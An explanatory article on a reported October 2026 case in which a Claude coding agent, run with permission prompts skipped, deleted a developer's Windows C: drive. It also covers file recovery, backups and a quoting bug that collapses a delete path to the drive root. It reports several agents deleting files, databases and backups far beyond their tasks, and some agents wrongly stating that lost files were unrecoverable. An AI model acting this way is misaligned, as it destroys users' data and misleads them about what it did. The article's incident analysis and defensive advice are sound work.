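# The October 2026 report that an AI agent deleted a user's Windows C: drive

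## What Zac Cook reported and what was added later

On 6 October 2026 Zac Cook, a software developer, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted the C: drive of his Windows computer. He identified the model as Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, and said daily backups had saved his data. He did not establish how the deletion had happened. Two days later a Polish news site and a Russian one added details, including a suspected cause, but they disagreed about who had suspected it.

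An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, to complete a task. Programmers use agents to write and test code, often for hours at a time, and much of that work involves creating and deleting files. Users of several companies' agents have posted accounts like Cook's of losing most of a drive during a routine job.

### The model, the agent software and the shell

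A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open or delete files. Agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, provides that ability. If a user asks an agent to clear out some old build files, the model writes a command. The agent software extracts the command, applies whatever permissions the user has set, and passes it to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. On Windows the shell is usually PowerShell or the older cmd.exe. The agent software then returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

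The shell handles a model's command exactly as it handles a typed one. The command normally runs with the user's own rights, so an agent can delete almost anything the user could. In an ordinary setup, the main check is therefore the one the agent software applies before passing on the command, and users can change how strict it is. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes a Manual mode in which most file changes, shell commands and network requests bring up a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval. Auto mode leaves the reviewing to another model, called a classifier, instead of the user.

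A user can also start Claude Code with the skip-permissions flag, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets the model's commands run without any permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this "unsafe in most situations" and says people do it anyway because the default settings make them click "approve" so often.

Windows gives each storage volume a letter, and C: is normally the one that holds Windows itself. The drive's top folder, called the root and written `C:\`, contains everything else on the drive, including the operating system, the installed programs and a folder for each user. Each user's folder holds their Desktop, Documents and downloads, as well as a hidden AppData folder where programs keep their settings. Many laptops have no other drive. In the forum post *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a Cursor user who had asked only for a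 copy of a code repository reported losing hundreds of gigabytes of documents, the entire Desktop apart from the shell of one folder, and nearly everything else on the main drive.

These accounts repeatedly mention the command `rmdir`, short for "remove directory". By itself it removes only an empty folder. Adding `/s` makes it a recursive delete, which also removes everything inside the folder, including subfolders and their contents. Adding `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. In *Disk D wipe out*, a thread on Cursor's forum about the loss of a different drive, a reply on the company's behalf confirms this and adds that the deletion bypasses the Recycle Bin. When a person deletes a file with the mouse, the Windows desktop moves it to the Recycle Bin, where the person can recover it, but a shell command removes the file directly.

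PowerShell has its own version, `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force`, but also accepts `rmdir` as an alias for `Remove-Item`. A reader therefore can't identify which shell was used from the word `rmdir` in someone's account.

Developers routinely delete build folders, and a recursive delete is the normal way to do it. The danger lies in the path, the part of the command that names the folder. If the path is `C:\` instead of a build folder, the same command works through the whole drive.

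Even then it seldom removes everything. Windows blocks the deletion of some files because a running program has them open, and of others because they are protected system files. So "deleted the C: drive" usually means that the agent deleted most of what was on the drive, which keeps its letter and file system. Formatting is a different operation, and nobody has suggested that Cook's drive was formatted.

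### The thread of 6 October

In a thread of three posts, Cook wrote that the agent had deleted his C: drive and that the model was Opus 5.5. He said his data survived because he made daily backups to a Synology NAS (network-attached storage, a separate box of disks reached over the local network). He also said that hooks should have blocked `rmdir` in certain directories. A hook is a user's own script that the agent software runs before an action and that can block the action based on fixed rules.

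That last remark is the only technical clue in the thread. It doesn't establish that `rmdir` was the command that ran, because Cook may have named it only as the best-known way to lose a drive. It is also unclear whether he meant that he had such hooks and they failed, or that he should have had them.

Cook did not give the command or the agent's task. Without the task, it is impossible to tell whether the agent was supposed to delete any files. The Cursor user above had asked only for a copy of a repository, which does not require deleting personal files. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user had told the agent to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, and it went on to delete files across the C: drive. Cook's agent may likewise have deleted more than it was asked to, or it may have had no reason to delete anything.

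He also did not name the agent software. The model name "Opus 5.5" does not identify it, because Cursor and other programs also offer Claude models, and each program has its own permissions. He did not describe his permission settings, so readers of the thread could not tell whether he had approved the destructive command, an automatic check had allowed it, or there was no check. He did not publish a session log, which would probably have answered most of these questions.

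Finally, he did not mention whether Windows still ran, which would help show whether the deletion removed mainly the user's files or part of Windows as well. The Codex user noticed a problem only when "permission denied" errors appeared for certain files in AppData. By the end, some 700 GB had gone and the user had to repair the operating system. In *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, also on OpenAI's forum, the author was away from home when the agent answered that a folder was empty. When the author returned five hours later and tried to log in, Windows crashed, and after a restart the screens showed only a black background. If Cook's system still worked, he might also have been able to look for traces of the command on the spot.

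The thread shows only that a named user said that an agent running a named model had wiped his system drive, and that he had backups. There is no particular reason to doubt him, and other users have described similar losses. But the thread does not establish whether the fault lay with the model, the agent software, the shell, Cook's own settings or some combination of them.

### What the reports of 8 October added

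The fuller of the two later accounts is Bliźniuk's (2026) *Claude skasował cały dysk programisty. Anthropic ma dla niego jedną poradę* ("Claude wiped a programmer's entire disk. Anthropic has one piece of advice for him"), published on the Polish technology site Instalki. Bliźniuk reported that Cook had been using Claude Code and had started it with the skip-permissions flag. The Russian news site Life.ru published the other account, *«Это же безумие»: Нейросеть самостоятельно удалила жёсткий диск разработчика* (2026), about four hours later.

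The two agree on the main additions. Both name Claude Code as the agent software, report that Cook recovered about 98% of his data from his backups, and say that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Cook and recommended auto mode. If they are right, the agent software was Anthropic's own and the model could run shell commands without a permission prompt, which fills two of the largest gaps in the thread.

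The accounts agree slightly less than they appear to, because only Bliźniuk names the flag. Life.ru describes a mode in which the AI could carry out commands without constant confirmation, and adds that Cook himself said he had switched the checks off. That description fits the flag well. Without Cook's statement it would also fit auto mode, which also spares the user most of the prompts, but Cherny is unlikely to have recommended auto mode to someone who was already using it.

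Life.ru and Bliźniuk also give different reasons for Cook's decision to run the agent with its checks off. Life.ru reports that he wanted it to work for long periods without human intervention, and that he was used to running sessions of many hours and had never had this sort of trouble. According to Bliźniuk, Cook found the standard safeguards burdensome and felt that they treated him like a child who needed watching. He could have held both reasons. Only Life.ru mentions the earlier trouble-free sessions. They help explain why a developer careful enough to make daily backups would run an agent this way, but they are weak evidence about the risk. He could have had the same run of sessions because such accidents are rare or because the agent had not yet had occasion to produce the wrong command.

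Both accounts point to a syntax error in a PowerShell command, but they differ on an important point, which is who identified it. Bliźniuk says Anthropic later described the problem as garbled PowerShell syntax. Life.ru presents the error as Cook's preliminary assessment and says only that it could have been the cause.

If the diagnosis came from Anthropic, someone there had presumably examined the command or a record of the session, and the cause would be close to settled, whereas a diagnosis from Cook, who had just lost the drive, would be an informed guess. Bliźniuk gives no quotation, date or name for Anthropic's supposed finding. Cherny is the only Anthropic employee mentioned in either account, and neither says he diagnosed the problem. He offers a remedy, which he could have done without knowing the command. The more cautious attribution, to Cook, is therefore better supported, and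 the PowerShell error is best treated as a suspicion.

The suspicion is also vague. "Syntax error" ordinarily means that the shell rejected a badly formed command, in which case the command would have deleted nothing. For the explanation to work, the command must have been malformed in a way that still let the shell run all or part of it on the wrong target. That can happen on Windows, but neither account includes the command, so there is no way to check whether it happened here.

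Other differences are smaller. Bliźniuk writes that the drive's contents vanished in a fraction of a second. This is surely a figure of speech, because a recursive delete removes files one after another and a full system drive holds hundreds of thousands of them. He also describes auto mode as the default for users of "higher" plans, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists the Pro, Max and Team plans. Neither slip affects the story much, but they suggest some caution about details that only he reports.

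Life.ru reports that after the loss Cook set up additional restrictions to stop the AI from deleting certain folders. These may be the hooks mentioned in the thread, in which case he added them after the accident and they played no part in it. But "additional" could also mean that he already had some restrictions in place. According to Bliźniuk, Cook accepted some of the blame but thought the manufacturer should have provided part of the protection, and he wished for a permanent, built-in block on deleting the operating system.

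Bliźniuk credits "Reddit, MADRobot" at the foot of his article without linking to either. The only source Life.ru mentions is Cook's posts on X. Each account contains details that the other lacks, so the later one is probably not just a copy of the earlier. Their most likely common source is the replies under Cook's thread, where he and Cherny seem to have answered each other. No more reliable outlet appears to have quoted those replies, so everything added after 6 October, including the words attributed to Cherny, rests on two secondary reports.

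| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted the C: drive | Cook, 6 October | His own account, without a command or log |
| The model was Claude Opus 5.5 | Cook, 6 October | His own account, which both reports repeat |
| Daily backups to a Synology NAS saved the data | Cook, 6 October | His own account; both reports mention the backups, but only Bliźniuk names the Synology NAS |
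| Hooks should have blocked `rmdir` in certain directories | Cook, 6 October | His remark, which does not show that `rmdir` ran |
| The agent software was Claude Code | Bliźniuk and Life.ru, 8 October | Agreement between two secondary reports |
| Permission prompts were off | Bliźniuk, who names the flag; Life.ru, which describes the setting | Agreement in substance; Cherny's reported advice fits |
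| Earlier long sessions had gone without trouble | Life.ru | One secondary report |
| A PowerShell syntax error was the cause | Anthropic, according to Bliźniuk; Cook, according to Life.ru | No published command, and the attributions conflict |
| Cook recovered about 98% of the data | Bliźniuk and Life.ru | Agreement on the figure, with no account of how anyone measured it |

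## Recovering the files, and why the backup worked

Cook had a recent backup, so he could skip most of the usual recovery work. For a user without one, the first hour matters most, because a running computer keeps overwriting the deleted data. The safest order is to stop further damage, look for copies stored elsewhere, and only then try recovery software, which often fails on the solid-state drives that most PCs now have.

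### Stopping the agent and the writes

A recursive delete of a full drive takes minutes, so ending it early saves the files it has not yet reached. The stop key in the agent software may not be enough, because the shell is a separate process and can keep running after the agent software stops waiting for it. Closing the terminal window and then ending any leftover `cmd.exe`, `powershell.exe` or `bash.exe` in Task Manager stops both the agent software and the shell. If the user can't find the right process within a few seconds, holding down the power button is the better option.

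Asking the agent to repair the damage is risky because every command it runs may write to the disk. An agent that has made a mistake also tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse, as Abdelwahab observes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account by the cloud hosting company Railway of a different deletion.

The next step is to disconnect the computer from the network by turning off the Wi-Fi or pulling the cable. Programs such as OneDrive and Dropbox keep a local folder and an online copy identical, so they copy deletions as well as new files. Disconnecting may stop them partway. The user should also pause any scheduled backup, from the NAS itself if possible. A backup that runs that night will record a nearly empty drive, and if only the latest copy is kept, it will replace the good one.

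After that, the aim is to write nothing more to the drive. Microsoft advises anyone hoping to recover a file to "minimize or avoid using your computer", because Windows treats the deleted file's space as free and may put something else there. Searching for advice on the damaged PC fills that space with cached web pages, and downloading a recovery program to the PC is worse. The user can do the search and the next few steps on a phone.

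### What deletion leaves on the disk

Windows normally formats its system drive with NTFS, a file system built around a master file table. The table has at least one record for every file, with the file's name, dates and a list of the clusters (small fixed-size stretches of the disk) that hold its contents. When a program deletes a file, NTFS removes its name from the folder's index and marks its record and clusters as free for reuse. It doesn't erase the contents, so deleting a large file is much faster than writing it.

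Recovery software uses this by searching the table for records that NTFS has freed but not yet reused. It follows each record's list of clusters and copies out what it finds, usually under the original name. If NTFS has reused the record for a new file, the software can still search the free space for the byte patterns with which many file types begin. This second method recovers photos and PDFs without their names or folders, and it fails on files that were stored in scattered pieces. It is little use for source code, which is plain text and has no distinctive opening.

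On a magnetic disk, deleted data stays in place until Windows overwrites it. A drive that has just lost hundreds of gigabytes has so much free space that a few minutes of ordinary use will probably overwrite only a small part of the deleted data, so recovery often works well.

A solid-state drive (SSD), by contrast, can't write new data directly over old. It has to erase a whole block of flash memory cells first, and it runs faster if it does so in advance. For that it needs a list of the data that the file system has abandoned, which Windows supplies through a command called TRIM. Microsoft's *Fsutil behavior* defines TRIM, also known as delete notification, as a notice to the storage device of the clusters that a deletion has freed. NTFS gained it with Windows 7, according to Microsoft's *What's New in NTFS*, and the drive maker Western Digital says it is on by default in Windows 10 and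 11.

Once an SSD has processed a TRIM command, it usually returns only zeros when a program reads the trimmed clusters, even if it has not yet physically erased them. Windows does not trim the master file table, because it remains in use. Recovery software may therefore list thousands of deleted files with the right names and sizes, then produce files full of zeros. Very small files, up to roughly 700 bytes, can still be recovered because NTFS keeps their contents inside the table record. Microsoft's store listing for its free tool, Windows File Recovery, describes its use on SSDs as "limited by TRIM".

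The command `fsutil behavior query DisableDeleteNotify` shows the setting. The result is easy to misread, since 0 means that TRIM is on. As idata points out in *fsutil behavior query|set DisableDeleteNotify command to query or set Trim*, on the forum of the SSD maker Solidigm, the value is 0 even on computers with mechanical drives. It shows how Windows is set up, not whether a particular drive has received the command and acted on it. Some external USB enclosures never pass it on. A user who sees 0 should expect little from a recovery scan, but should still try one if there is no other copy of the files.

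### Whether to switch the computer off

In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user reports that Google's agent Antigravity wiped the C: drive of an Acer laptop on 21 July. The agent then urged the user to turn the machine off as soon as possible, because Windows writes temporary files every second it runs. This is sound advice for a magnetic disk. It also assured the user that the files were still magnetically present on the drive, which would be wrong if the laptop had an SSD, as most recent laptops do.

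If the disk is magnetic and there is no backup, there is a strong case for cutting the power immediately. Holding down the power button is better than shutting down normally, because Windows writes to the disk during shutdown as it closes its logs and sometimes installs updates. NTFS normally survives a power cut because it keeps a journal of its changes.

Turning the PC off quickly helps less with an SSD, because Windows generally sends the TRIM commands soon after the deletion, and most of the harm is done before anyone reaches the power button. Those commands may have missed some clusters, but a later TRIM pass can still reach them. Windows 11 runs TRIM on a schedule, typically once a week, according to Pureinfotech's *How to check, enable (or disable) TRIM for SSDs on Windows 11*. Everpure's *Microsoft Windows Server 2012, 2012 R2 and 2016*, a storage company's guide, describes the PowerShell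 command for such a pass on Windows Server, `Optimize-Volume` with the option `-ReTrim`. It covers every unused sector of the volume, including any that the first commands missed. Leaving the PC on for several days while deciding what to do is therefore a bad idea on an SSD as well.

Switching the computer off, however, loses anything that exists only while it runs, which may include an unsaved document in an editor and the command in the terminal window. Windows may also fail to start again, as happened to the user who came home to find 1.5 TB of documents gone. Many Windows 11 PCs encrypt the system drive with BitLocker, and another computer can then read the drive only with its recovery key. Owners can usually look up the key in their Microsoft account from a phone, and it is safer to do so before they need it.

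For most people with an SSD, it is worth spending a few minutes saving open documents and the agent's session log to a USB stick before switching off. The decision matters little for a user in Cook's position, who has last night's backup on another device.

### Looking for copies before trying to undelete

Cloud services are the first place to check, because their retention periods are already running and checking them from another device does no harm to the damaged disk. OneDrive and Dropbox keep deleted files for a limited time, commonly 30 days on personal plans, and also keep earlier versions of changed files. These are listed on the service's website under deleted files or version history. The ordinary folder view will probably be missing the same files as the PC. Programmers can also check the remote copy of each code repository, which holds everything they have pushed.

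This step alone can be enough. The Antigravity user reported total and irreversible loss in their first post, but later wrote that they had recovered most of the files from cloud sync. Windows still needed a complete reinstallation, and the motherboard needed a firmware update.

Windows may have its own copies of the files. If the owner has turned on System Protection, the Volume Shadow Copy Service takes a snapshot of the drive when Windows creates a restore point. Snapshots appear under "Previous Versions" in a folder's properties and in the output of `vssadmin list shadows`. The owner can recover whole files from a snapshot, with their names and folders. TRIM does not damage the snapshot, because Windows preserves the old data for as long as it lasts.

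Shadow copies also have weaknesses. They sit on the same disk, Windows deletes the oldest when space runs short, and a program with administrator rights can delete them all. Many PCs have none. A user who finds some is better off copying the folders to another disk than running System Restore, which rolls back Windows and its programs but doesn't recover personal documents, and writes heavily to the drive.

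### Restoring to another disk and checking the result

Whatever their source, the files should be restored to a different disk. Restoring a backup over the damaged drive can overwrite files that are missing from the backup but might still be recoverable from the drive. Reinstalling Windows on that drive carries the same risk. A new SSD costs little compared with a lost project, and the owner can keep the old drive unused until they are sure that nothing is missing.

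Recovery software is the next step for any files the copies did not cover. It is best to remove the drive, connect it to a second PC and run the software there. Windows File Recovery runs from the command line as `winfr source: destination:`, where the source and destination are separate drives. Its regular mode suits NTFS drives, and its extensive mode searches more widely. It does not work on cloud storage or network shares, so it can't recover files that an agent has deleted from a NAS. If the files are irreplaceable and no copy exists, a professional recovery firm should examine the drive before anyone else tries to recover them. Even a firm may well find nothing on a trimmed SSD.

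Checking the restored files takes longer than people expect, because a damaged file can still have the correct name and size, even if it contains only zeros. The user needs to open a sample from each important folder, starting with the newest files, and build or run each project. If the backup program stores checksums, the user can compare them with those of the restored files to check the ones they didn't open.

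### How a nightly backup to a NAS works

Synology's software offers two main ways to back up a Windows PC. Active Backup for Business copies the whole machine. A small program on the PC takes a shadow copy, so that the files it reads don't change partway through, and sends the contents to the NAS. After the first run, it sends only the blocks that have changed. The NAS keeps multiple versions, and the owner can restore a single file from them or start the PC from a USB stick and rebuild the entire drive, including Windows and all the programs. Synology Drive, which is more like a private Dropbox, can back up chosen folders continuously or on a schedule, and keeps several versions of each file.

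A full image needs more space and a longer first run, but after losing a C: drive it saves days of reinstalling. It also includes the hidden AppData folder, which people seldom think to select. Backing up only selected folders takes less space and time, so it can run more often. It is unclear from Cook's statements and the two news reports which method he used. Bliźniuk adds only that the copies ran at night and that the loss slowed his projects for a moment. That suggests he restored an image rather than reinstalling Windows, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

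The backup schedule limits how much work can be lost. If a backup runs at 02:00 and the agent deletes the drive at 17:00, anything the user created or changed in between is missing from the backup, which could be up to 15 hours of work. A user who started at 09:00 would lose up to eight hours of their own work, minus anything they had pushed to a remote repository, though an agent may also have been working overnight. If the deletion had happened at 01:59, just before the next backup, the gap would have been almost 24 hours. If the 02:00 backup had failed unnoticed, the gap at 17:00 would have been 39 hours. Hourly backups cut the usual gap to an hour or less.

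Keeping older versions matters just as much. The next scheduled backup runs at 02:00, nine hours after the deletion, and records the drive as the agent left it. A NAS that keeps a week of versions still has the files, but one that mirrors the PC deletes its copies too, unless the owner notices the loss and stops the backup first.

Nobody has stated the basis of Cook's 98%. It could be a share of bytes or of files, or he could have estimated it at a glance. If the drive held 1 TB, the missing 2% of bytes would be 20 GB. A programmer doesn't type that much in a day, so most of it would have been downloads, build output or folders that the backup skipped. If the figure refers to files, 2% of half a million is 10,000, and installing one project's code libraries can create that many in an afternoon. Neither figure measures how much the missing files mattered. A nightly backup misses the newest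 files, which are often the hardest to replace. Cook seemed relieved, and Life.ru quotes him as saying that he would have been crushed without the backups.

### PocketOS, Baude and Davidov

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, kept its database on a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage. In April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that a single request to Railway deleted the live database and all the volume's backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and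 confirmation emails.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane's complaint that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data they protected. The agent's access was too broad. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token, a stored credential, to manage web domains and had no idea it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that it covered the entire account. Railway would have given a person deleting the volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it carried out the same request from a program immediately.

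Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used. He mentions "disaster backups" that Railway keeps offsite regardless of the customer's settings, and says that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. In either case, Crane could not see or restore the surviving copy himself.

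Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a Railway customer cited the PocketOS case after a command inside a database had destroyed its tables. The accepted answer on Railway's forum was that the company's snapshots protect against losing a volume, but this volume was intact and only its contents were gone. The customer had set up no backups.

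William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost far less data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported in November 2026 that Claude, asked to renumber pages, deleted a year of his constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) ("You have a right to be angry") adds that he came back from lunch to a message from Claude admitting the deletion and saying that the files could not be restored. That was probably true of the local disk, but he later recovered the files through Dropbox. An agent working in a shell normally can't see what a cloud service has kept, so its claim that files are permanently lost deserves little weight.

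Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, came closer to losing his files permanently in February 2026. He had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop and let it delete temporary Office files. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder it had assumed was empty. The folder held 15 years of family photos. They were not in the Trash and had also disappeared from iCloud, probably because the deletion had synced. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and disk recovery software both failed, but doesn't explain why. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the photos began to download.

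Baude and Davidov recovered their files because a sync service keeps deleted files for a limited period, but this works only if someone notices the loss before the period ends. Davidov's agent reported the deletion immediately, but if it had removed one old album without saying so, his wife might not have opened the folder for a year. Backups have the same limit. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2), Railway's staff told another customer that the data had disappeared before the oldest remaining backup was made, so every copy showed an empty database. They did find the data another way. Railway's *Backups* lists retention periods of 6 days for daily copies, 27 for weekly ones and 89 for monthly ones. A customer who chooses only the daily schedule has less than a week to notice a loss.

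### Keeping copies out of an agent's reach

The simplest explanation is that Cook's backup survived because the command targeted C: and the backup was on the NAS. If so, even a carelessly set up NAS would have protected it. Backups on such a NAS might not survive an agent that deletes files from a network folder, or one that finds a large directory of old backups while looking for space to free up.

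An agent can normally use every login that Windows has saved for its user. If the NAS appears in File Explorer as drive Z: and the user can delete files there, so can the agent. The backup program should therefore have its own NAS account, and the user's everyday account should not have permission to write to the backup folder. The NAS administrator's password should be kept in a password manager on another device. PocketOS, by contrast, had a credential for everything in a file that the agent could read.

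Separate accounts still leave the backup program's login on the PC, where another process might use it, by design or by accident. Snapshots on the NAS protect against this because the NAS takes them itself, and a program that can write to a shared folder can't change earlier snapshots of it. On recent models, Synology also offers immutable snapshots, which even an administrator can't delete until a set period has passed. They take up space until then, so the period has to be short enough for the disks to hold them.

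| Where the copy is | What an agent with the user's rights can do to it | What limits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow copies on C: | Delete them, if it has administrator rights | They fail with the disk |
| NAS folder open as a drive letter | Delete or overwrite everything | Only snapshots on the NAS, if there are any |
| Synced cloud folder | Delete the files, and the service copies the deletion | The service's retention period |
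| NAS backup under its own account | Nothing directly, unless it obtains that login | The number of versions kept |
| Immutable snapshot on the NAS | Nothing until the period expires | The length of the period |
| Unplugged USB disk | Nothing | The owner's memory for plugging it in |

Railway has since made similar changes. Abdelwahab reports that the company now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, whether a person or a program requests it, and that it also delays deleting the backups. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends scheduled exports of the database to separate storage, and says that only such offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume.

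The same guide opens with a rule that applies equally to a home NAS: "A backup you have never restored is unverified." It has the user restore the latest copy into a scratch database, compare each table's row count with the live version, look at some recent entries, and write down how long the restore took and how old the copy was. For a Windows PC, the equivalent is to restore one project to a spare disk and build it, and to start the computer once from the recovery stick. These tests can reveal, before an emergency, that the stick doesn't start the machine or that the only record of the NAS password is a text file on the C: drive.

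## How a command meant for one folder can delete a drive

Without the command that ran on Cook's computer, any account of what went wrong there is a guess. Other losses are better documented. In most of them, the model's command was intended to delete something small, but the shell received a path to something larger. The failure that best matches the suspected PowerShell error happens because two shells apply different rules to the quotation marks in the same line.

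### A quotation mark that ends the string too early

Suppose an agent is trying to delete a folder called `C:\Users\Ana\old project`. Shells use spaces to separate the parts of a command, so a path with a space in it needs quotation marks, as Microsoft's page on PowerShell parsing explains. Without them, `rmdir /s /q C:\Users\Ana\old project` tells cmd.exe to delete two folders, `C:\Users\Ana\old` and a folder called `project` in the current directory. Tutorial Reference's *batch script how to delete a directory and its contents* warns that an unquoted path like this will fail. However, if `C:\Users\Ana\old` exists, cmd.exe deletes it.

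There is a second difficulty in PowerShell, whose own `rmdir` doesn't accept `/s /q`. The command stops with an error and deletes nothing. A model working in PowerShell may therefore pass the job to cmd.exe with `cmd /c`, which means "run this command, then exit". The whole command goes in quotation marks, and the path needs its own pair inside them:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\Ana\old project\""
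```

Many programmers would see nothing wrong with this line. The backslash before each inner quotation mark is meant as an escape character, which makes the next character an ordinary part of the text. Backslashes work this way in Bash, the usual shell on Linux, and Microsoft's *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments* gives the same rule for programs written in C. The habit of putting a backslash before quotation marks probably comes from there.

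PowerShell's escape character is the backtick, according to Microsoft's *about_Special_Characters*. *Escape characters, Delimiters and Quotes*, a reference page, explains that the designers wanted to leave Windows paths, which are full of backslashes, unchanged. Microsoft's quoting rules tell users to put a backtick before a double quotation mark that should not end the string. A backslash doesn't have that effect, so PowerShell reads the line like this:

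| Characters | How PowerShell reads them |
|---|---|
| `cmd` | The program to run |
| `/c` | The first argument |
| `"` | The start of a string |
| `rmdir /s /q \` | The contents of the string, including the backslash |
| `"` | The end of the string |
| `C:\Users\Ana\old` | A separate argument |
| `project\` | Another argument, after the space |
| `""` | An empty string, which adds nothing |

The quotation marks happen to balance, so PowerShell reports no error. It now has to start cmd.exe. On Windows a new program receives its arguments as one line of text and splits them up itself, as Microsoft's developer blog points out, whereas on Unix the shell does the splitting. PowerShell therefore joins the arguments back together, with quotation marks around the one that contains spaces:

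```
cmd.exe /c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\Users\Ana\old project\
```

cmd.exe has its own rule for quotation marks after `/c`, which *How cmd.exe extracts a command* sets out. It keeps them only if several conditions hold, and one is that the text between them is the name of an executable file. `rmdir /s /q \` is not, so cmd.exe removes the first quotation mark and the last one and runs what remains:

```
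rmdir /s /q \ C:\Users\Ana\old project\
```

This is a valid command. In practice, `rmdir` accepts several folders and deletes them in turn, and the first one here is a lone backslash. According to Microsoft's page on `rmdir`, a path beginning with a backslash starts at the root directory, whatever the current directory is. Nothing follows this backslash, so the path is the root directory. With `/s /q`, `rmdir` deletes everything in it without a confirmation prompt.

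This root is the root of the shell's current drive. Ana's path begins with `C:`, but if the shell's current folder is on D:, the command empties D: first.

The quotation marks that the model added as a precaution cause the error, not the space in the folder's name, since `\"C:\Users\Ana\old\"`, which has no space, goes wrong in the same way. The error is hard to spot because the original command names the right folder in full.

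The result also depends on the version of PowerShell. Windows comes with version 5.1, which passes on the single backslash. Version 7, a separate download, usually doubles a backslash just before a quotation mark it has added. cmd.exe then receives `\\`, which normally begins a network address, so the command may fail before it does any harm, but this isn't a reliable safeguard.

### Drives lost this way

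In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was deleting `pycache` folders, where Python keeps temporary files, for a Reddit user. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) reports that the model's script called `rmdir` through the older command line and put backslashes before the quotation marks where PowerShell needed backticks. The command line interpreted the stray backslash as the root of the current drive and erased the drive without a confirmation prompt.

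The Cursor user in *Agent wiped D* asked an agent running the model Grok 4.6 to delete a desktop app it had built in the same session. The deletion failed at first because the app was still running and Windows had locked its files. The agent tried again with `rmdir /s /q`, sent from PowerShell through cmd.exe, and about 80 GB disappeared from the D: drive. Cursor's staff replied that this sounded like incorrect quoting between the two shells, which "collapses the path to the drive root". They were already tracking the bug.

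Staff gave the same explanation in the thread *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*. The agent there had copied the wrong code repository, and the user told it to delete that copy and fetch the right one. Staff also mentioned a few similar reports from the preceding weeks. Neither thread shows the full command, so the diagnosis depends on the staff's knowledge of other cases. Even so, models from different companies seem to have made the same error, and any model that tends to write `\"` could repeat it.

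Staff in the first thread also advised opening Cursor from the project's own folder to limit the agent to that project. That would not have helped here, because a lone backslash leads to the root from any folder on the drive. Staff in the other thread wrote that there is no sandbox isolation on Windows.

### Printing the command, and using only one shell

There is a harmless way to see what the second shell receives. With `echo` in front of `rmdir`, cmd.exe prints the command instead of running it:

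```
cmd /c "echo rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\Ana\old project\""
```

In PowerShell 5.1 this prints `rmdir /s /q \ C:\Users\Ana\old project\`, where the lone backslash is visible. An invented folder name like this one is best for the test, because cmd.exe treats an ampersand outside quotation marks as the end of one command and the start of another. A real folder called `R&D` could therefore make it run something unexpected.

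EchoArgs, a small program that Microsoft's scripting blog recommends for untangling complicated command lines, is the wrong tool for this problem. It prints the arguments it receives, but it follows the C rules, under which `\"` is a literal quotation mark, so it would show a single argument that looks almost right.

Replacing the inner backslashes with backticks repairs the command:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q `"C:\Users\Ana\old project`""
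```

PowerShell passes the inner quotation marks to cmd.exe, which strips only the outer pair. This is correct but fragile, because it depends on exactly how PowerShell passes quotation marks. The bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes* records that commands of this kind broke when PowerShell's developers tried a more consistent method. The developers later kept the old treatment for cmd.exe.

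It is simpler to leave cmd.exe out, as Herter also recommends:

```
Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'C:\Users\Ana\old project' -Recurse -Force -WhatIf
```

Only PowerShell parses this line, and it takes everything inside single quotation marks literally, except that an apostrophe in a folder's name has to be typed twice. With `-WhatIf`, which Petri's PowerShell guide also demonstrates, PowerShell reports what it would delete without deleting anything. If the report names the right folder, the user can run the line again without that option.

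In PowerShell, `-LiteralPath` turns off wildcards. With the more common `-Path`, square brackets mean "any one of these characters", so the path `[locale]` matches folders named `l` or `a` but not the folder named `[locale]`. Web developers often use such names, and they appear in *Critical incident*, a thread about a Cursor agent that left its repository and deleted a user's Documents folder. The command chain looked like a harmless copy but ended in `rmdir /s /q`, and its paths included `[locale]` and `(auth)`. Cursor's staff said that cmd.exe and PowerShell handle these symbols inconsistently. PowerShell, for example, runs whatever is inside unquoted parentheses.

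None of this protects against a correctly written command with the wrong path in it.

### The same folder under two names

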